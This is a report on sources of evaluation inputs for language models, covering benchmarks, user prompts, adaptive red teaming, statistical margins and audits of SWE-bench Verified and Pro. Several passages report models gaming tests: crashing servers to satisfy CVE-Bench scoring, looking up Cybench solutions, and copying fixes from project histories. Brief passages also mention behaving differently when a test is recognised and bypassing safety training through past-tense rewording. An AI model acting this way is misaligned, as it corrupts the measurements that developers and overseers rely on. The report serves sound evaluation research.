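# Where the inputs for evaluating language models come from: fixed test sets, users' prompts and adaptive red teaming

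## What is an evaluation input, and what can a result be used to claim?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of writing to continue or answer the text it receives. Nobody can tell from its code what it will do well and where it will go wrong, so developers, government institutes and customers run evaluations. An evaluation is a planned test in which they give the model something to respond to and score the response. In an explainer, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three uses for evaluations: deciding whether a model suits a particular task, following the progress of the field, and assessing risk.

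An evaluation input is the prompt, conversation, document or task environment that the evaluator gives to the model. An examiner may have written it years ago, a user may have typed it last week while trying to fix a spreadsheet, or an attacker, human or automated, may have composed it seconds ago in response to the model's last refusal. The same model can look very different depending on which of these inputs it is given.

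### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four parts: the input, the tested system with its settings, the scorer, and the aggregation of many scores into one number. In GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the input is a question with its answer options and any instructions the evaluator adds. The tested system is the model plus everything that shapes its output, such as how randomly it chooses words or how long it may reason before answering. The scorer is the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. A rule that compares letters is enough for GPQA, but an essay needs a human reader or a second model with a marking scheme. Aggregation then combines the scores, usually into a percentage.

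Each part can change the percentage even when the model stays the same. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, two companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. Open Evals, a team at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes two ways of scoring a multiple-choice question. The evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, or let the model write its answer freely. Comparing probabilities can give credit to a model that would have written something outside the options if it had answered freely. Aggregation also affects the result. If a model solves a problem in one try out of five on average, its average score is 20%, but its expected score is 67% if the evaluator counts a problem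 as solved when any of five independent tries succeeds.

Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harmful responses in a safety test describes the model together with the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the threat the evaluators had in mind and the sampling method, not the model alone. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, applies the same caution to ordinary scores and treats the grader as no less important than the test. This report focuses on inputs and discusses settings, scorers and aggregation where they change what can be learned from an input.

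### Three sources of inputs

To sort most inputs by origin, we can ask whether someone finalized the input before running the tested model on it, and whether it came from a person's own need or from a wish to test.

A fixed test set, or benchmark, is a collection of inputs, such as GPQA, that is chosen in advance for testing and given unchanged to every model. Because the questions don't change, results can be compared between models and over time, which is why, as CSET notes, developers usually put benchmark scores at the top of an announcement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends such tests especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

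User-generated inputs come from people who wanted something from a model, such as a corrected essay, a working script or advice about a rash. Evaluators collect these prompts afterwards and can give them unchanged to every new model, as they can with GPQA's questions. The difference is where the prompts came from. A live conversation can't be reused in this way, because a user's second message depends on the model's first reply. Some collections are harder to classify. On Chatbot Arena, a website that CSET describes, visitors put their own questions to two chatbots and vote for the better response. Some visitors presumably arrive with a real problem, and others come to see what the chatbots can do.

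Adaptive red teaming is a search for failures in which each new attempt depends on how the tested model answered earlier ones. Nobody needs the answers for their own sake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, says the method's key advantage over benchmarks is that a red team can design inputs to bring out a particular model's worst behaviour. A campaign is one complete effort from a fresh start, however many attempts it takes. If an evaluator sends the same list of attacks, word for word, to each new model, the list is a fixed test set, even if its tone is hostile.

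Knowing that a model wrote an evaluation input doesn't settle what kind of input it is or what the result can be used to claim. Builders of test sets used to pay crowd workers to write large numbers of questions, and Open Evals reports that language models now do that work. An evaluator can also have a model play the user in a simulated conversation with another model, or have a model write attacks and revise them after each refusal. The results of these evaluations support quite different claims.

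### What people want a result to show

The most modest claim is that the model answered a certain number of the questions in the test set correctly under particular settings. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the model's performance across the wider population of similar questions. Both margins of error must account for the model's inconsistency from one try to the next, but the margin for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also account for which questions happened to be in the set.

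Claiming that a model has an ability, such as scientific reasoning, goes further than claiming that it would perform similarly on similar questions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. Whether the test then measures that ability is a question of construct validity. Some test builders don't claim to measure an ability. For example, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) explicitly presents its scores as evidence of performance, not of underlying competence.

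Claims that one model is better than another face both difficulties. NIST analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In such cases, the evidence does not settle which model would do better on another test of the same kind. Open Evals recommends that a developer with the top score claim only to be "the best on these samples for this specific task", since the samples are hoped, but not guaranteed, to represent the ability. A fair comparison also needs the same scoring for both models. NAAIMES is less strict about using the same prompts, because a model's result on a prompt whose wording suits it badly is little evidence of what it could do.

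Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs per response or per conversation in real use. To estimate it, an evaluator needs inputs in roughly the proportions in which users send them. A large and varied test set is not enough, because its proportions may still be wrong.

One reproduced example is enough to show that a failure exists, and it hardly matters where the input came from. Kaur points out that such an example settles whether the model can produce the output at all, which no number of clean results can do. It doesn't show how often the model produces that output.

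An upper bound on a failure's rate, such as "in fewer than one conversation in 10,000", is far harder to establish. The evaluator must count every trial, including those without a failure, and have reason to think the trials resemble actual use. A red team that finds no failures has not, by itself, established such a bound. Bengio and colleagues warn that bugs often evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

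### The mix of inputs

Claims about use depend on how two mixtures compare. The test distribution is the mix of inputs that an evaluation uses, with the weight each kind receives. The deployment distribution is the mix that the model meets once people use it. If *wᵢ* is the share of inputs of kind *i*, and *fᵢ* is the model's failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

*F* = *w₁f₁* + *w₂f₂* + … + *wₙfₙ*

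An evaluator sets the weights in a test, but in deployment users set them and can change them without notice. So *F* can differ between the test and deployment even if every *fᵢ* stays the same. The *fᵢ* may also change, for example if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), real tasks are typically more complex and variable than curated tests, and organisations have time to test only some of what a system will face. The paper compares an aggregate score to the record of a high jumper who has cleared the bar in 85% of attempts. That percentage doesn't help much in predicting the next jump, because it depends on how high the bar was. It is much more useful to know that the athlete reliably clears two metres.

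An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. A company tests its health assistant for replies that recommend an unsafe dose of a medicine. Three teams test the same model in the same week with the same scorer.

| Result (invented) | Inputs | Unit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 2,000 | a random sample of ordinary user prompts | prompt | How often does this happen in use? |
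| 30% failures | prompts that the team selected for difficulty | prompt | How does the model cope with hard cases, and does the next version cope better? |
| 9 successes in 10 | attacks that red teamers revised after each reply | campaign | Can a determined person bring this failure about, given that much effort? |

All three results can be true. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a thousand is of the difficult kind. Two million ordinary prompts then include 2,000 difficult ones, and a 30% failure rate on those gives 600 unsafe replies. If the model also fails on about one in 5,000 of the remaining 1,998,000 prompts, that adds about 400. The total is about 1,000 failures in two million prompts, or 1 in 2,000.

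The campaign figure also fits, because a campaign succeeds if any one of its attempts does. A red teamer who drew difficult prompts at random and learned nothing from the replies would still have a 92% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply in seven independent tries. With ordinary prompts, they would need about 4,600 tries to reach a 90% chance. A success rate per campaign therefore means little without the number of attempts each campaign allowed.

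These three results have different estimands, the statistical term for the exact quantity that a number should estimate. Reading the 30% as a frequency in use overstates the problem by a factor of 600. The 1 in 2,000 describes people who were not trying to make the model fail, so it doesn't measure the risk from deliberate misuse.

One result can also change without the other. If the developer fixes every failure outside the difficult prompts, the failure rate in use drops by 40%, to about 1 in 3,300, while the rate on the difficult set stays at 30%. If instead the customers change, so that two prompts in a thousand are difficult, the failure rate in use rises to about 1 in 1,250 even though the model hasn't changed.

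Selecting difficult prompts is still useful for comparing two versions of the assistant. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures, which makes it nearly useless for this purpose. A thousand difficult prompts yield around 300 failures, enough to detect a sizeable improvement.

### Why the difference matters for decisions

Bengio and colleagues observe that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They attribute the gap to three limitations of current testing.

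Many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to pick the right option on a multiple-choice question, which makes its score too high.

Benchmark results also poorly predict how a model behaves in use, even when the scores are sound. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. That may be slightly too strong, since the researchers did measure the errors, and non-standard inputs could presumably have exposed them before release. The inference is harder to dispute in the other case they cite,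 where models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting.

The remaining limitation is that nobody can anticipate every way a model will fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, which a list of present-tense requests would miss.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) covers 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. These cases show that the problem occurs in all three fields, but, as with red-team findings, they can't show what share of deployments it affects.

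Governments are giving tests more weight. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as NAAIMES summarises it, requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. To demonstrate this, a developer has to report a score and also explain how the inputs behind it relate to the inputs that users will send.

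## What does a score on a fixed test set measure?

The source of the questions in a mathematics benchmark affects how much we can infer about a model's mathematical ability from a score of 82%.

### How questions get into the set

Some test builders take questions from human exams, such as AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Others write questions or pay people to write them, as with GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The programming tasks in SWE-bench come from public software repositories.

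*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. New items written by hand appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, items from older benchmarks in 42.6%, items from human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%, and items generated by a language model in 31.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because two thirds of the benchmarks mixed sources.

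Builders then choose among the candidates, which sometimes makes the final set unusual. Kearns (2025) describes how BIG-Bench Hard was built in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. About 450 authors had contributed 204 tasks to an earlier collection, on subjects from physics to sarcasm. The builders of the new set left out tasks with few examples or complicated scoring, kept 23 on which no language model had beaten the average human rater, and sampled up to 250 questions from each. The resulting 6,511 questions were hard for models of the time and could be marked by a computer, but it is difficult to say what larger population of questions they represent.

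A fixed set gives every model identical inputs and lets the builders settle the correct answers before any model runs, which makes marking easy. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Anyone can also repeat the test later, although, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, even the hardware can change the result.

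### From 82% to "good at mathematics"

Suppose the set has 1,000 problems and the scorer accepted 820 of the model's answers. To conclude from this that the model is "good at mathematics", we have to make six claims, each of which needs an assumption that the previous one didn't.

1. *The model solved 820 problems.* This assumes that the answer key is right and that the scorer recognises a right answer. If the instructions demand an unusual output format, a model may find the correct number and still lose the point.
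2. *It would solve about as many if it took the test again.* This assumes that the evaluator keeps the settings the same and that chance plays only a small part in the answers.
3. *It would solve about 82% of similar problems.* This assumes that the 1,000 problems are representative. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME's problems have convenient numbers because students must do without a calculator. A model's score on them would not predict its performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle.
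4. *It solves them by doing mathematics.* This assumes that the problems require mathematics and little else, and that the model did not memorise the answers in training. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty partly to reading comprehension, so a model could also fail because it misread the question.
5. *It can do mathematics in general.* This assumes that the problems cover the subject. A set of arithmetic word problems leaves out most of it.
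6. *It is good at mathematics.* This assumes a standard of comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, remarks that a score usually means little except beside the scores of other models. About a third of the benchmarks in the review came with a human baseline.

Statistics can help with repeat runs and with similar problems, but builders have to support construct validity with arguments and evidence of other kinds.

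### What 445 benchmark papers reported

To find out how often builders do this, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those by hand and kept 445.

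For each paper, an expert answered a set of questions about the concept the benchmark was meant to capture, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. For 46 papers, two experts answered the questions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages that follow are less exact than their decimals suggest.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measured, but Bean and colleagues considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. A little over half (55.2%) chose at least some items deliberately to cover a defined range of tasks, and 17.1% drew at least some at random. Many used data that was easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. Their paper says that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and "another" 27.0% did so in part, but later gives 27.0% as the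 overall figure. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Builders should define the phenomenon they want to measure and its component skills, keep unrelated difficulties out of the score, and sample items that represent the whole range of tasks. If they reuse old data, they should document its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the link between the test and the phenomenon.

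Bean and colleagues demonstrate the list on GSM8K. They approve of its clear definition and freshly written questions. GSM8K's creators had noticed that calculation errors could hide sound reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to make the calculator part of the benchmark, so that everyone tests under the same conditions. They would also have liked an analysis of errors. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its meaning becomes less clear when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

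The review is good evidence of what researchers write about their benchmarks, but weaker evidence of how many benchmarks are invalid, because a test can be sound even if its paper is careless, or poor even if the paper's definitions are precise. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Researchers can also use the scores themselves to check construct validity. Kearns explains the idea with MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a geography quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If scores on all tests correlate equally, they are no evidence of a mathematical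 ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared the resulting rankings of the models. They set aside eight benchmarks whose scores were too bunched together or depended too much on formatting.

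Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, whatever skill they were labelled as testing. Rankings on reasoning tests often matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched those on other reasoning tests, and only summarisation tests stood apart. By contrast, two safety tests with the same label, such as two tests of bias or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often produced nearly unrelated rankings. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. But a good score on one bias test is little evidence of how a model would do on another.

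When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped formats into only two categories, tests marked by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

The widely used bias test BBQ shows how a benchmark can end up measuring something else. For example, a model may be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. This is a problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

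I would be more cautious about the finding that reasoning and knowledge can't be separated.

Larger language models are better at most tasks, so scores on different tasks can rise together even if the tasks measure different abilities. Reading and arithmetic scores rise together in the same way among schoolchildren of mixed ages, because older children are better at both. Kearns compared 4,395 models on 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for model size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their result therefore shows that a high reasoning score isn't specific evidence of reasoning, but it leaves open whether models have a separate reasoning ability that better tests could isolate.

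Averaging several reasoning tests would not settle this. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers first need a theory of which abilities should go together and which should not, and can then check the scores against it. For example, if the theory links reasoning to working memory, a model with excellent reasoning scores and very poor memory scores suggests a problem with the theory or the tests.

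### The margin of error

For generalized accuracy, the model's performance on similar questions, there is a standard formula for the uncertainty. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

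A fixed test set is most useful for comparing models. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 75%, each on its own random sample of 500 questions. The margin of error on the difference is ±5.2 points, so the five-point lead could be luck. If both models answer the same 500 questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, and the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin shrinks to ±3.7 points and the lead is statistically significant. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible, since it requires no extra data.

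The formula works poorly on small test sets. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against such error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

In Miller's account, the formula assumes that the builders drew each question independently from an infinite, unseen population. In practice, questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller's corrected formula accounts for how strongly results within a group are correlated. If a model always gets either all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, the group counts as one question.

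On DROP, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test's 9,622 questions give only about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would. The correction nearly doubled the error on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

SWE-bench has a similar structure, because many of its tasks come from the same repository. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares several ways of redrawing SWE-bench's tasks to see which models could plausibly be the best. Redrawing within each repository, which keeps the mix of projects the same, changed the number of plausible leaders by at most one. Treating each repository as a group changed the leaders on some versions of the benchmark. The right method depends on the claim. For a claim about how models would do on other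 projects, the sample size is the number of repositories, which is much smaller than the number of tasks.

Convenience sampling is harder to correct, because nobody knows what population the items came from. If AIME's numbers are unusually easy to work with, adding another thousand AIME problems will shrink the margin of error, but the score will still be misleading for problems with harder numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used any random sampling, so most published error bars probably apply to a hypothetical population from which the items would be a random sample.

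### When the mix decides the winner

Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the weight given to each kind of input. For example, a company might want a model for mathematics and for drafting letters. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Mathematics | Letters | 80% mathematics, 20% letters | 20% mathematics, 80% letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% |
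| Model B | 70% | 80% | 72% | 78% |

Model A leads Model B by 12 points on a test made up mostly of mathematics, trails by 12 on one made up mostly of letters, and ties at 75% when the mix is even. The ranking changes only because the mix does. A larger test with the same mix would only make the evaluator more confident of a ranking that may be wrong for the company.

An average score gives every prompt equal weight, which makes sense if the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argued that they generally are not, and that the right weights depend on the application. They compared models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four benchmarks, weighting the prompts in different ways. Some weightings moved a model by as many as five places in the ranking.

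They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of them. On a news summarisation test, the top two almost never swapped. Random weights on 1,200 separate prompts mostly average out, so the exercise comes close to measuring the ordinary margin of error again, and the ANLI swaps mean that the top two models there are nearly tied. A real change of use, as in the company's case, instead shifts weight towards a whole kind of prompt at once.

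Later studies have tested such changes. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing a test's composition moved a model's accuracy over an average range of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. *BenchScope* (2026) looks at a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Weighting the six at random changed the top model in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Removing one benchmark that largely duplicated another barely changed the overall ranking but dropped the leader to fourth. A leaderboard may therefore show fairly well which models are strong without reliably showing which is best.

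The mix of easy and hard items matters in the same way, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out. If one model is better on easy items and another on hard ones, the builder's mix helps decide which model scores higher.

One remedy is to publish a separate score for each kind of input, so that readers can apply their own weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing scores weighted for a few typical deployments. Reweighting loses some precision. If the company's test has 400 mathematics problems and 100 letters, Model A's 84% has a margin of error of about ±3.0 points. Reweighting the same results for a company that mostly writes letters gives 66%, with a margin of ±7.7 points, because the 100 letters now determine most of the score.

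Reweighting also can't add kinds of input that the test set lacks. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of ordinary chatbot prompts. No choice of weights would make those benchmarks representative of everyday use.

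## Why do published test sets lose their value?

A fixed test set can become less informative without anyone changing a word of it. Four processes can cause this.

Contamination means that test items or their answers are in a model's training data, so the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Retrieval happens during the test, when a model with access to tools finds the answer on the web or in a file that the builders forgot to remove. A test published after a model's training ended can't be contaminated, but the model may still be able to retrieve the answers.

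A test set is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Defective items, such as questions with a wrong answer in the key, are usually there from the start, but they matter more as models improve because they make up a growing share of what the models still get wrong.

Suppose that a test has 1,000 items and that 100 of them reject correct answers.

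| Sound items solved | Score | Failures | Share of failures due to defective items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 550 | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 280 | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 145 | 69% |
| 100% | 90% | 100 | 100% |

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and 100 are defective because their answer keys are wrong. A model that answers every item correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 94% must have passed at least 40 of the defective items. It might have passed a few by luck, but passing 40 suggests that it had learned the answer key.

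### SWE-bench Verified

All four processes have affected SWE-bench. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature (an "issue") and the code from before programmers dealt with it. The model changes the code, and the change counts as a success if it passes a set of hidden tests. Most of the difficulties come from these tests, which the original programmers wrote to check their own fix.

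The first version of SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and drew on 12 Python projects. Many of its tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers began routinely reporting their scores on it when they launched models.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation into whether the models or the tasks were the cause. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even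 the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution fails if it gives the function another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

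The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies it to the whole set. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. If nobody could pass the 82 without knowing what the tests checked for, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the models were already close to that limit.

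They then went far beyond it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard page, lists a top score of 97.00% as of 1 September 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That means the model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those could probably be passed fairly, since OpenAI chose tasks that o3 failed often, not always, and a good programmer may guess a conventional function name. But good guesses seem unlikely to explain all 67 passes.

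OpenAI found a more likely explanation for many such passes in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", which could only have come from a later version of the software.

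To see whether other developers' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the human fix and up to 15 turns, and it could change its approach after each reply, so the probe was a form of adaptive red teaming. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini could recite parts of both from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI published examples without a count, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to a score.

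OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It has a stake in the matter because it sells models that compete on these leaderboards. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can make rival models, especially open-source ones, look better than they are. However, some of the most damaging evidence concerned OpenAI's own model.

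Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, called the error rate in SWE-bench Verified "relatively low" in an earlier review, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Both verdicts may have been reasonable, because defects that hardly matter when models fail half the tasks can account for most failures once models fail only a fifth, as in the invented test of 1,000 items.

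Other researchers found faults that make scores too high. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some issues spell out the fix word for word, and that some models found the human-written fix in the project's stored history and copied it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that had passed the tests, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They would have rejected many of these fixes. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so a rejection doesn't prove that a test was too weak. But *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which deals with over-strict tests, also cites a study of SWE-bench that strengthened the tests and reported "inflated success rates". A score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore be too high or too low.

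### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, its builders tried to prevent contamination by taking public tasks only from projects whose licences AI companies might prefer to avoid, and private tasks from start-ups' code. People also rewrote the issues and added lists of requirements. OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases in the new benchmark, and no model recited a complete fix.

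The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation less than half a year after making it.

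Most of the faults were familiar: over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. One task asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Leaving those tasks aside, both reviews found that roughly a quarter of the benchmark was likely to reject good work, so a programmer with no inside knowledge should score about 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%. Lucky guesses could explain so small a difference, but there is also direct evidence of copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects'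 histories.

OpenAI had an interest in this result too, since its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. But the benchmark's publisher, Scale, found even more to fix, and it had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product. Morph, a software vendor, reports that Scale released a revised version on 22 September. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two audits. In the first, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor then reviewed the flags. In the second, the revisers ran four combinations of models and coding tools on every task and had another model judge whether each failure was the fault of the model or of the task. The two audits flagged 200 tasks. By the end of the revision, the team had repaired 391 tasks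 and removed 89, together 66% of the original 731. Some repairs may have been minor, so the 66% doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate of 30%.

### Looking up the answers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, searched its old records to see how often models find answers during a test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes between a model that finds information revealing the solution and one that satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

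CAISI had too many transcripts (full records of what each model wrote and did) for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that three AI reviewers read each transcript, using the intended solution and a list of known tricks for that benchmark. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

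They confirmed six successful lookups. Four were on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, where GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once. The other two were on SWE-bench Verified, where o3 read a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair. These lookups made up 0.3% of the Cybench records and 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified. Cases in which a model gamed the scoring were also rare on SWE-bench Verified (0.2%), but they reached 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where the model must break into a server through a specific security hole. Several models instead overloaded the server until it crashed, which counted as a success.

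Hamin and Edelman present these figures as lower bounds, since the AI reviewers may have missed cases. Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. It's debatable how many of the lookups count as cheating, because CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't search for Cybench solutions, but the score overstates the model's hacking ability either way.

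Six cases would barely change a ranking, but CAISI's records came from models released in 2025 or earlier. A year later, the copying on SWE-bench Pro was serious enough that Artificial Analysis replaced the test.

### How FrontierMath Tier 4 filled up

A test can saturate even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI created FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians because older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the best models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, often spending weeks on a single problem. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the best score at launch was about 5%, and that Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

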